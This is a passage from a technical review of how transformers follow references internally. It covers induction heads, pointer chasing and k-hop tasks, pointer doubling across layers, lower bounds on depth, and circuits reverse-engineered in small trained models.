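In models with at least two layers, this difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as early on. During the same window, induction heads formed and the loss curve, whose decline was otherwise steadily slowing, had a visible bump. One-layer models showed none of these changes. The timing fits Trott's finding that previous-token heads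 emerge at around 2 billion tokens in the Pythia models, though those models had different training data.

Things that happen together need not cause one another, so the researchers also changed the architecture. They let each head blend every key with the key to its left:

$$k'_j = \sigma k_j + (1-\sigma)k_{j-1},$$

where $\sigma$ is a learned number between 0 and 1. This does the previous-token head's job inside a single layer. One-layer models now developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than before. In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the in-context learning.

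The evidence is weaker for larger models. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models, and they rated the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning there as medium and correlational. Other heads that depend on earlier layers may form in the same training window and contribute just as much. They also identified induction heads in these models only by whether the heads matched and copied on repeated random tokens. A head that used GPT-2's method would pass that test too, so the test can't show whether the keys or the query carried the label. Some of the heads did more than copy. One in the 13-billion-parameter model also matched words with their counterparts in another language, which suggests a label can be a meaning as well as an exact token.

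Attention heads that look up a token by its label form early in training in language models of many sizes, without training designed to produce them. This finding matters more for dereferencing than the broader claim about in-context learning. How these heads work is well established only in small models.

### Finding a name by elimination

A task that looks like a lookup can sometimes be solved without one. In indirect object identification, a model must complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary ... John gave ... to" with "Mary". Earlier work found that GPT-2 small does this with several classes of attention heads across many layers.

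In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained tiny models on a symbolic version of this task. Each input had two names, a repeat of one of them, and a marker where the model had to output the other name. The models had no MLPs and eight dimensions in the residual stream.

A single layer with one head gave each of the two names a probability of about 50%. With two heads, it reached 100% accuracy. If John is the repeated name, the first head adds roughly "Mary + John" to the output and the second adds roughly "Mary − John", so John cancels out and Mary remains.

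According to Adhikari, the second head attends to the repeated name and to whichever opening name differs from it. A single layer can't make that choice for a given pair of names, because the query at the marker is always the same and each key depends only on its own token and position. The ratio of attention between the two opening names is therefore the same whichever of them is repeated. The reported pattern probably comes from averaging over names with different scores. The task doesn't require such a choice, because one head can add both opening names while the other subtracts the repeated one. On average, the second head did put half its attention on the repeated name.

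This model works by elimination and never looks up a value by its label, so its success does not contradict the claim that a narrow model needs two layers for that lookup.

Adhikari also trained a model with two layers of one head each, which performed similarly well. To see how the layers interacted, he subtracted the first layer's output from the input to the second head's query, key or value, one at a time. Accuracy fell by about 100 percentage points for the query, 93 for the value and 27 for the key. He concludes that the model relies mainly on query and value composition, unlike Elhage and colleagues' induction heads, which rely on key composition.

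Part of the largest drop may reflect general damage to the model. A model that had only lost track of which name was repeated could still guess between the two and be right half the time, but the intervention reduced accuracy to near zero. There was also no separate test set, because every training batch contained all 60 possible inputs.

Adhikari suggests that GPT-2's circuit may be more complicated because the model had to learn many other things at once. That is plausible, but these experiments don't test it. They do show that two small models can solve the same task in different ways, so we can't tell from the task alone how a larger model solves it.

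### A variable's type in a weight-sparse model

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) found a circuit much closer to an induction head in a model trained on Python code. They set most of the model's weights to zero by keeping only the largest entries of each weight matrix after every training step. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each unit then has few connections, which makes its role easier to trace.

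The task is to remember a variable's type. A program sets `current = set()` or `current = ""`, and the name `current` comes up again later. The model must then choose between `.add`, which suits a set, and `+=`, which suits a string. The circuit works as follows:

1. A head in layer 4, which attends to recent tokens, copies the name `current` onto the `set()` or `""` token.
2. A head in layer 6 uses the later `current` as its query and the copied name as the key. It matches the two and copies the type to the final position.

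This is key composition again, except that the equals sign separates the label from the value. Gao and colleagues call the algorithm two-hop because information moves twice, but it performs only one dereference.

The circuit uses four query-key channels and three value channels, where a channel is one coordinate of a head's vectors. These channels connect to the rest of the network through 100 edges, or nonzero weights, some of which the task may not need. A simpler circuit from the same paper, which chooses the right closing quotation mark, used nine of its components' 41 edges.

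For each of 20 coding tasks, the researchers used an algorithm to search for the smallest set of units that could still perform the task to a fixed standard when all other units were held at their average activation. When they instead ablated this circuit and left the rest of the network intact, performance collapsed. The circuits were therefore both sufficient and necessary for the tasks, at least under this kind of ablation.

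Gao and colleagues had good reason to prefer average activations to patching between paired programs. The two programs in a pair use different types but the same variable name, so patching would miss the part of the circuit that carries the name.

Those results are about the circuits as a group. After inspecting the variable circuit, the researchers say only that they "believe" the model uses this algorithm. The task gives limited support for this, because the variable in this version is always called `current`, so a model could attend to any `set()` or `""` token without checking which variable it belonged to. Adding a second variable of the other type would show whether the model uses the name to find the value.

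It is less clear whether ordinary models work this way. Training for sparsity favours solutions with few connections, and the resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same pretraining loss. The circuit is therefore neat partly because of how the model was trained. A dense model could spread the same algorithm over many heads or use a different one.

There is some evidence that sparse and dense models are alike. Largely the same tokens are hard for both to predict, although that is only a similarity in behaviour. The researchers also trained sparse models together with maps, called bridges, that translate a sparse model's activations into those of a dense model. When they changed the quotation-mark type in a sparse model and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to output the other mark. They did not apply this method to the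 variable circuit. The circuit is good evidence that a transformer can learn from code to look up a value by its label, but for dense models it is a hypothesis to test. Sparse models are too inefficient to replace dense ones, because they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation for similar ability.

### Lookup by position and lookup by label

Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026), in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, compared the two ways of addressing directly. They trained the same 12-layer architecture, with one head per layer, on two tasks with the same structure. Short versions could look like this:

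```
number task   c  f  a  2  3  1
letter task   c4 f2 a7 da gf bg
```

In the number task, each number is the distance to go back. The final 1 leads to the 3, and the 3 leads to `f`, the answer. In the letter task, the second letter of each pair is the label of an earlier pair. The final `bg` leads to `gf`, which leads to the answer, `f2`. Each pair is a single token, so the label and its contents are already together, and the model can skip the previous-token step and do each lookup with one head.

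The researchers classified heads by shuffling the tokens. A head is positional if its attention stays at the same positions after the shuffle, and symbolic if its attention follows the tokens. Accuracy reached its maximum only once the heads had become clearly positional or symbolic. The letter task needed only symbolic heads, while the number task needed positional heads for the jumps and symbolic heads to preserve the answer through the remaining layers.

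The learning curves also differed. The model learned the number task one hop at a time, from one hop up to four, but it learned all four lengths of the letter task almost simultaneously. Urrutia and colleagues explain this by the order in which the heads emerged. Each additional hop in the number task required another positional head to form, whereas every problem in the letter task depended on a symbolic head in the last layer, which was the last to form. The evidence is mainly the timing and attention patterns, so this explanation is plausible but not causally established.

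The difference was greatest on longer inputs. The models had trained on sequences of 17 tokens, and the researchers lengthened these by adding irrelevant tokens at the start, without changing the jumps. The letter model stayed above 90% accuracy at lengths up to 850 tokens, but the number model barely generalized to longer inputs.

Their explanation comes from rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle proportional to their position. In the simplest positional head, with one pair of coordinates and rotation angle $\theta$, a number $s$ at position $n$ gives position $j$ the score

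$$\cos\big((n-j-s)\theta\big).$$

The score is highest at the correct position, $j=n-s$. But a cosine repeats, so in a long input some other position will be nearly a whole number of turns away and score almost as high. The gap between the best and second-best scores is at most $2\pi^2/n^2$, which is 0.068 for 17 tokens and 0.002 for 100. A symbolic head can instead represent eight letters as directions 45° apart. Without rotation, this gives a gap of $1-\cos 45° \approx 0.29$ at any input length, and slow rotation reduces it only gradually.

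These limits apply to a head with a single pair of rotating coordinates, not to every lookup by position. In the binary-address circuit, the correct cell's score exceeds the next-highest scores by the same margin for any memory size, because each extra address bit adds a coordinate to the keys.

GPT 5.4, GPT 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed a similar contrast when they had to do one-hop versions of the tasks without a reasoning stage. At a length of 32, all three scored below 50% on the number task and above 88% on the letter task. At a length of 100, they scored below 10% on the number task and above 65% on the letter task. These results fit the theory but don't show that it explains the models' failures. Counting back through a prompt may also be harder because a model's tokens don't necessarily line up with the items it has to count.

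## Following k references in about log k layers

Most of the lookups described so far took a single hop. A transformer that follows a chain of k hops one at a time needs at least k attention layers, but it can use far fewer if every position works on its own part of the chain at the same time. The theory behind this starts from an older problem about communication between two people.

### Pointer chasing between two people

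Alice and Bob each have a private list of $n$ pointers. Every pointer is a number from 1 to $n$ that refers to an entry in the other person's list. Write $f_A(x)$ and $f_B(x)$ for the pointers at entry $x$ of the two lists. The chain starts at Alice's first entry and then alternates:

$$z_1=f_A(1),\qquad z_2=f_B(z_1),\qquad z_3=f_A(z_2),\ \ldots$$

They must announce $z_k$, or just one bit of it. This problem, called pointer chasing, goes back to work by Papadimitriou and Sipser in the early 1980s.

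Alice and Bob can take turns, with Alice sending $z_1$, Bob sending $z_2$, and so on, for $k$ messages of about $\log_2 n$ bits each. With a million entries and ten steps, that comes to about 200 bits. Nisan and Wigderson asked what happens when the two may exchange only $k-1$ messages. According to *A Tight Lower Bound on Distributed Random Walk Computation* (2011), they can then do essentially no better than to have Alice send Bob everything she knows. For methods that use no randomness, the minimum is proportional to $n - k\log n$, or on the order of a million bits in the same example.

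To see why, suppose that Bob has to speak first. He doesn't know $z_1$, so, like the sender in the earlier argument about one-layer memory lookups, he can't tell which of his entries matters. Unless his message has on the order of $n$ bits, Alice learns almost nothing about the right pointer. Now suppose both are told $z_1$ without using a message. The remaining chain is one step shorter and starts in Bob's list, but it is Alice's turn to speak, so the wrong person goes first again. Repeating the argument uses up all the messages before the chain ends.

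Randomness helps a little. Alice can add to her first message the pointers at a few times $n/k$ of her entries, chosen at random. The chain visits about $k/2$ of her entries, so it probably reaches one of the sampled ones, and Bob can then take Alice's step himself. *Gadgetless Lifting Beats Round Elimination* (2024) credits Nisan and Wigderson with a randomised protocol that uses about $(n/k+k)\log n$ bits. This is close to the best possible, because *Pointer Chasing with Unlimited Interaction* (2025) gives a lower bound proportional to $n/k + k\log(n/k)$ for $k-1$ rounds.

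Pointer chasing in few rounds therefore requires a lot of communication. A transformer is well suited to this because every position receives its own vector in each layer, even though the number of rounds is limited to the number of layers.

### The k-hop task

Sanford and colleagues turned pointer chasing into a task for sequence models by repeating the lookup of an induction head. Let $X_i$ be the token at position $i$. One hop from $i$ leads to the position just after the most recent earlier occurrence of the same token:

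$$\text{find}^1(i)=\max\{\,j\le i : X_{j-1}=X_i\,\}.$$

If there is no earlier occurrence, the chain ends and the answer is a blank. Otherwise, $\text{find}^k(i)$ is the position after $k$ such hops, and the answer to the k-hop task is the token there. The paper's example is the string `baebcabebdea`:

```
position   1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9 10 11 12
token      b  a  e  b  c  a  b  e  b  d  e  a
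```

The last token is `a`, and the most recent earlier `a` is at position 6, so the first hop leads to position 7, which holds `b`. The most recent `b` before position 7 is at position 4, so the second hop leads to position 5, which holds `c`. A third hop is impossible because `c` doesn't occur before position 5. Each hop searches only to the left of where it starts, so the second hop skips the `b` at position 9. A model that used the latest `b` in the whole string would wrongly answer `d` for the second hop.

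Reference chains in programs fit this format. If we remove the equals signs from `k = 7`, `j = k`, `w = j` and `v = w`, and then ask about `v`, we get a four-hop problem:

```
position   1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9
token      k  7  j  k  w  j  v  w  v
```

The hops lead from position 9 to 8, 6, 4 and finally 2, which holds the root value.

### Pointer doubling

Four layers are enough for this problem, and the first two are those of an ordinary induction head.

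1. In layer 1, every position copies the token to its left.
2. In layer 2, every position finds the most recent match for its own token and copies the position number and token it finds there. Position 9 now holds a pointer to 8, position 8 a pointer to 6, and position 6 a pointer to 4.
3. In layer 3, every position attends to the place its pointer refers to and copies the pointer stored there. Position 9 attends to 8, which points to 6, so position 9 now has a two-hop pointer to 6. At the same time, position 6 obtains a two-hop pointer to 2.
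4. In layer 4, position 9 attends to 6 and copies its two-hop pointer, along with the token 7. Two hops and two more make four.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | k | 7 | j | k | w | j | v | w | v |
| One-hop pointer, after layer 2 | – | – | – | 2 | – | 4 | – | 6 | 8 |
| Two-hop pointer, after layer 3 | – | – | – | – | – | 2 | – | 4 | 6 |
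| Four-hop pointer, after layer 4 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | 2 |

Position 6 had already computed half the hops when position 9 used its result. A fifth layer would extend the reach to eight hops and a sixth to 16. Much of this computation is wasted, because every position computes pointers and the answer depends on only a few of them.

The theorem of Sanford and colleagues says that a causally masked transformer with one head per layer and a constant number of dimensions solves the k-hop task with

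$$L=\lfloor\log_2 k\rfloor+2$$

layers. To attend to position $s$, a head uses the query $(\cos(2\pi s/N),\,\sin(2\pi s/N))$, where $N$ is the length of the text, and each position's key has the same form. The correct position then wins by a margin of only about $2\pi^2/N^2$, the same shrinking gap that limited the simplest positional heads of Urrutia and colleagues. The theorem deals with this by allowing very large queries and numbers with about $\log N$ bits. It also allows the MLP to compute any function of a single position's vector. It therefore establishes that suitable weights exist, and says nothing about whether training finds them.

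For values of $k$ that are not powers of two, the printed proof appears to be one layer short. It writes $k$ in binary and adds up the hops for each digit, but the step that should add $2^{\ell-1}$ hops adds only half as many. For three hops, the formula gives three layers, but after three layers of this construction a position holds only the results of one hop and two hops.

The repair is to let each position store two pointers, one for $a$ hops and one for $a-1$. Following the first leads to pointers for $2a$ and $2a-1$ hops, and following the second leads to pointers for $2a-1$ and $2a-2$. By choosing the right pair in each layer, a model can reach any $k$ in $\lceil\log_2 k\rceil+2$ layers. Rounding the logarithm up instead of down adds at most one layer, which doesn't affect the logarithmic growth but matters for the comparison with trained models. Doubling may not be the fastest method,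 since a bound for related circuits, discussed in the next section, has a logarithm to base 3.

### How much depth is necessary

Sanford and colleagues also argue that the number of layers must grow in proportion to $\log k$. Their argument depends on an unproven conjecture about computations spread over many machines that exchange messages in rounds, where no machine has enough memory for the whole input. According to the conjecture, the machines need a number of rounds proportional to $\log N$ to tell whether a graph is one ring of $N$ nodes or two separate rings of $N/2$ nodes. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Fast attention mechanisms*, describe such conjectures as widely believed and cite a link to circuit complexity that helps explain why they are hard to prove.

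The argument first shows that the machines can simulate each layer of a transformer in a constant number of rounds. It then translates the ring problem into a k-hop problem. For each edge between nodes `u` and `v`, the text contains nine tokens:

```
* u + v u + v * _
```

Suppose that `u` appears later in the text. The latest `u` in this block is the fifth token, so the first hop leads to the sixth token, `+`. The earlier `+` is the third token, so the second hop leads to the fourth, `v`. Starting from `v`, two hops lead to `u` through the asterisks. Two hops therefore cross one edge in either direction.

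The text repeats the list of all $k$ edges $k/2$ times, so the next edge always appears to the left. After $k$ hops, the chain has crossed $k/2$ edges, and it is back at its starting node only if the graph consists of two rings. A narrow transformer that solved this with too few layers would give the machines a faster method than the conjecture allows. The repetition makes the text about $4.5k^2$ tokens long, so the result covers $k$ only up to roughly $\sqrt N$.

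The result supports logarithmic growth but not the exact formula, since it doesn't determine the constant of proportionality. It also applies only if the number of dimensions times the number of heads grows more slowly than $k$. The trained models were far outside that range, with at least 128 dimensions for chains of at most 16 hops.

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved the first lower bound for multi-layer transformers with a causal mask that needs no conjecture. It concerns a different kind of chain, through $L$ tables of values. Every lookup after the first takes two inputs, the previous result $i_\ell$ and an extra number $w_\ell$:

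$$i_{\ell+1}=z_{\ell+1}(w_\ell,\, i_\ell).$$

The extra numbers are at the end of the prompt, and the tables come in reverse order of use. Because of the mask, no position inside a table can attend to the extra numbers, so it can't combine its own lookup with the next one in advance, which rules out doubling. With $L$ layers, the model's width must grow as a power of the prompt length $n$, while with $L+1$ layers a power of $\log n$ is enough. A transformer without the mask needs only about $\log L$ layers, since all its positions can attend to the extra numbers.

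This helps explain why the k-hop task is easier. Everything a position needs to join two hops lies to its left. But the theorem does not prove the $\log k$ bound for the k-hop task, so that bound still depends on the conjecture. The theorem is also weak at realistic sizes. It excludes models in which heads × dimensions × bits of precision is at most $n^{2^{-4L}}$, which is about 1.06 for two layers ($L = 2$) and a million tokens ($n = 10^6$).

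The limits of a single layer can be proved without conjectures. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) uses a communication argument to show that one narrow layer cannot compute $f(g(x))$ when the prompt lists the values of $f$ and $g$. The proof treats $g(x)$ as given, so the obstacle is the lookup in $f$, as in the addressed memory discussed earlier. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) proves that one attention-only layer with $k$ heads cannot solve the task for $k+1$ hops. The proof encodes $k+1$ bits as a text whose chain leads to their parity, which $k$ heads in one layer cannot compute.

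### Models that cannot double efficiently

Doubling works only if each position can fetch something different. Sanford and colleagues show this with a version of pointer chasing for $k$ people, each of whom holds one stretch of the text. In every round, each person writes a message on a shared board, and the person whose pointer comes first in the chain always writes last. They need either $k$ rounds or messages whose length is at least proportional to $N/k^6$. Several kinds of model can be rewritten as such protocols. In the table, $m$ is the number of dimensions, $H$ the number of heads and $p$ the number of bits per number.

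| Model | One round is | Alternative to $k$ rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | a layer | $m$ at least of order $N/k^6$ |
| Kernel attention with $m'$ features, such as Performer | a layer | $mm'Hp$ at least of order $N/k^6$ |
| Attention to a window of $w$ tokens and every $g$-th token, such as Longformer | a layer | $(w+N/gk)\,mHp$ at least of order $N/k^6$ |
| One-layer transformer that writes out steps | a written token | $mHp$ at least of order $N/k^6$ |

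In a recurrent network, the message is the hidden state that passes from one stretch of text to the next. The result also covers Mamba, which runs as a recurrent network when it generates text. Kernel attention replaces the softmax with a product that lets the model condense all keys and values into one small matrix, so each person can write a short summary that serves every query. Ordinary attention has no such summary, because each of the $N$ queries weights the text differently and a person would have to answer each one separately.

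The one-layer transformer uses ordinary attention, but each new step adds only one query, so short messages are again enough. Unless it is very wide, it has to write at least $k$ tokens before the answer. For 16 hops, it has to write at least 16 tokens, while the doubling circuit needs six layers and no written tokens.

The factor $k^6$ makes these bounds loose. $N/k^6$ is about 4 for a million tokens and eight hops, and below 1 for 100 tokens and three hops. The results describe what happens as texts become very long, and can't explain a failure on a short one.

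Attention can take less than quadratic time in the length of the text and still follow $k$ hops in about $\log k$ layers. Liu and colleagues studied a method that does this, in which each query attends only to keys that are close to it and finds them with hash tables instead of comparing all pairs. It makes sense that this works for pointer doubling, because each query has only one position to find.

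### What the trained models could do

Sanford and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models with two to six layers and between roughly 500,000 and 5 million parameters. Each input had 100 tokens, the first of which gave the number of hops, from 0 to 16. The rest was a random string over four letters in which no letter immediately followed itself. The models had to give the correct answer at every position in the string, and most of them saw new examples throughout training. The smaller versions, with four heads per layer and 128 dimensions, had the following limits:

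| Layers | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest number of hops with small error | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

The three-layer model stayed below 1% error for one and two hops, but its error rose quickly with more hops. The limit for six layers may be higher than 16, since the experiment didn't include longer chains.

These limits double with every layer, as the theory predicts. Sanford and colleagues say they match $\lfloor\log_2k\rfloor+2$, but that formula would allow three hops with three layers and seven with four. Rounding up instead gives exactly the limits in the table. This is weak evidence that the models learned the doubling method, since the doubling circuit's real reach fits the limits better than the published formula does.

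Past these limits, the models did worse but still beat chance. The four-layer model had a 61% error rate at 16 hops, compared with 75% for guessing among four letters. Sanford and colleagues suggest that short strings and a small alphabet make other methods possible. With four letters and no immediate repeats, the previous occurrence of a letter is four positions back on average, so a hop covers about three positions. A layer that gathered about the last ten letters could work out the first few hops in its MLP. The models had enough room for this because they had more dimensions than the input had tokens. Doubling the number of heads and dimensions helped about as much as adding a layer but required many more parameters.

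### Where the attention heads looked

To find out how the models solved the task, the researchers compared attention maps with the hops. A head matches $\text{find}^j$ if every position attends to the position $j$ hops away. For each $j$, they gave each head a score between 0 and 1, averaged over ten inputs, where 1 means a perfect match on every input.

The four-layer model's attention maps fit the worked example above. On four-hop problems, heads in layers 2 and 3 matched one hop and a head in layer 4 matched two hops. Layer 3 has to attend one hop away to produce two-hop pointers, because it joins the one-hop pointer already stored at each position to the one stored at the position it attends to.

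For the six-layer model, Sanford and colleagues show one head from each layer on a single 16-hop input. The head in layer 1 attended to the previous token, and the others compare with the doubling circuit as follows:

| Layer | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hops to the attended position in the circuit | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Hops to the attended position in the trained model | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 |

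The match is close, but these heads can't be the whole mechanism. After layer 4, a position holds information about where at most four hops lead. A layer-5 head that attends three hops away can extend this to seven hops, but the layer-6 head needs information about where eight hops lead. Another of the four heads in layer 5 probably supplies the missing pointer, unless the model takes some hops by other means. The scores over ten inputs show the same general pattern of longer jumps in deeper layers.

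On 16-hop problems, which the four-layer model mostly got wrong, the map of one head in layer 2 still matched one hop, but no deeper head's map strongly matched any number of hops. In the six-layer model, the map of one head in the last layer matched one, three, five or seven hops, depending on how many the problem required.

All of this evidence is correlational, because attention maps don't show what a head copied or whether the answer depends on it. Patching could settle this. In the program with root value 7, one could replace the vector at position 6 just before the last layer with the vector from a run in which the root value is 2. If the model doubles, the answer should change to 2, because position 9 reads its last two hops from position 6, and the same replacement at position 8 should have no effect. If the model instead passes the value along one link at a time, the answer should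 change only with the replacement at position 8.

The same architecture can learn either to double the number of links followed with each layer or to follow one link per layer. When Sanford and colleagues trained a six-layer model on only 1,000 examples, it overfitted on most tasks but did fairly well on three hops. Its heads in layers 4, 5 and 6 all matched a single hop, which suggests that it moved the answer one link per layer. Models trained on 3,000 examples came close to the accuracy of models trained on new examples throughout. The relay that researchers have found in pretrained language models also does not use doubling.

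### Reusing one layer

From layer 3 onwards, every layer of the doubling circuit performs the same operation, so a model could reuse the same weights. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) tested looped transformers, which send the residual stream through the same layer or block of layers several times. They prove that a single layer with at most three heads can solve $k$ hops in $\lfloor\log_2k\rfloor+2$ passes. The layer needs more than one head because the first two passes do different jobs from the rest. The proof builds on Sanford and colleagues' construction, so the same doubt applies when $k$ is not a power of two.

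In their experiments, the strings had 256 letters from an alphabet of four, so guessing would give about 25%. The accuracies were:

| Distinct layers | Passes | 16 hops | 32 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| 1 | 6 | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| 1 | 1 | 48.9% | 49.0% |
| 2 | 1 | 68.8% | 59.4% |
| 3 | 1 | 97.2% | 73.0% |

One layer applied six times did as well as six separate layers with six times as many parameters, so the task requires depth but hardly any additional weights.

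It is less clear that these models relied on doubling. Six layers of the doubling circuit reach 16 hops, and 32 hops would take a seventh. The ordinary three-layer model is even more puzzling because it scored 97.2% on 16 hops, while three layers of doubling reach only two. Some other method must contribute, perhaps one that handles several nearby hops at once, so high accuracy on long chains over four letters does not by itself indicate doubling.

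A later paper, *Reproducing Recurrent Transformers* (Berni, Vullo and Kavuncu, 2026), reports much lower scores on the 32-hop task, using strings of the same length and alphabet. A single layer scored 46.8% with one pass and 66.0% with six. A CoTFormer, a looped model whose later passes can also attend to vectors from earlier passes, scored 66.2%. The 0.2-point difference is about the size of the sampling error on 50,000 test examples, and each model was trained only once.

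Looping is unlikely to have caused the low scores, because an ordinary six-layer model reached only 61.3%, compared with 99.6% for Saunshi and colleagues. The training setup is a more plausible explanation. Berni and colleagues trained only on 32-hop problems and gave feedback only on the final answer, so a model gained little from learning to follow two or four hops. Sanford and colleagues mixed in short chains and gave feedback at every position, which rewards each doubling as soon as the model learns it. Adding short chains to the 2026 experiment would test this explanation. For now, the experiment supports the claim that repeated passes help, but not that they solve the task.

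Saunshi and colleagues also trained looped language models on ordinary text and tested them on variable assignments such as `a=1, b=2, c=a, d=b, d=?`. A standard model with 24 layers and a billion parameters averaged 47.5%. Four layers used six times averaged 56.9%, compared with 19.4% for the same four layers used once, although the looped model was clearly worse than the standard one at predicting text. Half of the problems needed one hop and half needed two, so the test doesn't measure whether looping lets a language model follow long chains.

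## Reverse-engineered circuits for chains and trees

The attention maps of Sanford and colleagues suggest how a transformer might follow a chain, but they don't show what each head contributes to the answer. Two other studies from 2024 traced whole circuits in small trained models and checked them by intervention. One used chains of symbols, and the other used trees in which the model had to find the path from root to leaf.

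### The retrieval problem

Muşat (2024), in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, defines a relative of the k-hop task called the retrieval problem. The input consists of pairs of symbols that link up into a chain, followed by the chain's first symbol. With three steps, and leaving out the other chains that serve as distractors, an input could be

```
position   1  2  3  4  5  6  7
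symbol     c  d  b  c  a  b  a
```

The final `a` leads to `b`, `b` leads to `c`, and `c` leads to `d`, which is the answer. When the number of steps, $D$, is 1, this is the task an ordinary induction head performs. Each symbol begins only one pair, so it always leads to the same next symbol, unlike in the k-hop task, where a letter can recur many times and the result of a hop depends on where the search starts. The problem can be worded as a chain of equations, and Muşat also used this wording to test large language models.

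His lower bound on the number of layers rests on two assumptions about attention:

1. A position can attend to another only if the two already share a piece of information, such as a symbol or the position of a pair.
2. A position that attends to another copies everything stored there.

The second assumption is generous because it ignores the limited width of a real model. The chain passes through the seven positions in the order 7, 5, 6, 3, 4, 1, 2. Neighbours in this row share exactly one piece of information. Positions 7 and 5 share the symbol `a`, 5 and 6 belong to the same pair, 6 and 3 share `b`, and so on. The pieces therefore form their own row: `a`, first pair, `b`, second pair, `c`, third pair, `d`. In general, there are $2D+1$ pieces.

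Every position starts with two adjacent pieces, its symbol and its pair. It can merge only with positions whose pieces overlap its own, so what it holds is always an unbroken run. If runs have length $\ell$ before a layer, a position can gain at most $\ell-1$ pieces on each side, which gives a new length of at most $3\ell-2$. Starting from 2, the lengths are 4, 10 and 28, or $3^t+1$ after $t$ layers. The last position has to hold everything from `a` to `d`, so it needs

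$$3^t+1\ge 2D+1, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad t\ge\log_3(2D).$$

With fewer layers, the answer cannot have reached it.

The same assumptions give a stronger result. The last position is at the end of the row, so its run can grow usefully in only one direction. After $t$ layers it has gained at most $1+3+9+\dots=(3^t-1)/2$ pieces, and it needs to gain $2D$, so $3^t\ge 4D+1$. For a single hop, this requires two layers, as an induction head does, rather than the one that Muşat's formula would allow. For three hops, it requires three layers rather than the formula's two.

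Neither calculation includes the causal mask. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds it to a similar set of rules and finds that $L$ layers can follow between $2^{L-1}-1$ and $(3^{L-1}-1)/2$ hops, depending on the order of the pairs in the text. For three layers, that is three or four hops, and the paper reports that a trained three-layer model reached the predicted maximum.

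All these limits depend on the first assumption, which real transformers can break. A head can attend to a fixed position, or evenly to every position, without having anything in common with them. The one-layer network that copies a whole memory and uses its MLP to select from it works this way. Muşat presents the bound as a strong counterargument to the view that sudden new abilities in larger models are an artefact of how researchers measure them. The bound gives a reason why more depth could make a new ability possible. But the trained models of Sanford and colleagues still beat chance well past their limits, so a minimum depth for a perfect solution doesn't have to produce a sudden jump in performance.

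### Three layers for three hops

The shortest circuit for the example is worth working through, since none of the trained models used it.

1. In layer 1, the second symbol of each pair copies the first. Position 2 now also holds `c`, position 4 holds `b` and position 6 holds `a`.
2. In layer 2, every position looks for a copied symbol that matches its own symbol, and takes the symbol next to it. Position 7 gets `b` from position 6. At the same time, position 6 gets `c` from position 4, and position 4 gets `d` from position 2.
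3. In layer 3, position 7 searches for the `b` that it has just received. It finds the copy at position 4 and takes both `c` and `d`.

Pointer doubling reaches only two hops in three layers. This circuit reaches three because the search for `b` adds a hop to the one position 4 has already made. This works because only one pair begins with `b`.

### Training on the answer alone

Muşat trained his models on inputs with $N=4$ interleaved chains of equal length. Each symbol was a fresh vector of four random numbers, joined to a rotary code for its position, so the models had no fixed vocabulary to memorise. Each input ended with the first symbols of the four chains in random order, and the model had to produce an output for each.

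He trained some models to output only the last symbol of each chain and others to output the intermediate symbols as well, which he calls an implicit curriculum. For each training target, he trained eight models at every depth from one to eight layers, with eight heads per layer and a 128-dimensional residual stream.

Training on the last symbol alone failed in all 64 runs, even though the chains had only three steps. The final loss (mean squared error) was always above 0.7. The symbols' components have a variance of 1, so a model that always output zeros would have a loss of 1, and one that output the average of the four possible answers would have a loss of 0.75. The failed models may therefore have learned little more than where in the input the chains end.

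Sufficiently deep models learned chains of five steps with the intermediate symbols as additional targets. Models needed more layers to learn symbols further along the chain, and in every run they learned the symbols in order from the first hop to the last.

This comparison used one training recipe and 10,000 steps, so it doesn't show that a model can never learn from final answers alone. The models of Sanford and colleagues learned up to 16 hops without having to output intermediate symbols, but their training included short chains. Both successful setups reward the model for following part of a chain. In Muşat's three-step task with final answers only, a model that has learned one or two hops still can't name the last symbol.

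### Three models, three circuits

To see what his models had learned, Muşat trained three more on three-step chains. Each had 12 layers with one attention head per layer and reached an error below 0.01. Only four of the 12 heads in each model contributed to solving the task.

In all three circuits, the first useful head connected the two symbols of each pair, so that later heads could find the second symbol by looking for the first. After that, the circuits were very different. The remaining three heads can be arranged in several ways. The last position could fetch `b`, `c` and `d` one after another. Or position 4 could fetch `d`, position 6 could then take `c` and `d` from position 4, and the last position could collect all three symbols from position 6. Mixtures are also possible.

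Three heads would have been enough, as the circuit above shows. Muşat notes that in one of the models, the heads in layers 7 and 11 could have been a single head. Training did not reward using fewer heads, since the model had eight layers to spare.

He worked out the circuits by eye from the attention maps and then checked them by ablation. For the idle heads, he replaced the attention weights with an even spread or made each position attend only to itself. For the useful heads, he substituted an artificial map that put all the weight on the position he expected the head to attend to. The error stayed below 0.05 in every model. When he also removed any one of the useful connections, the error rose to between 0.17 and 0.89.

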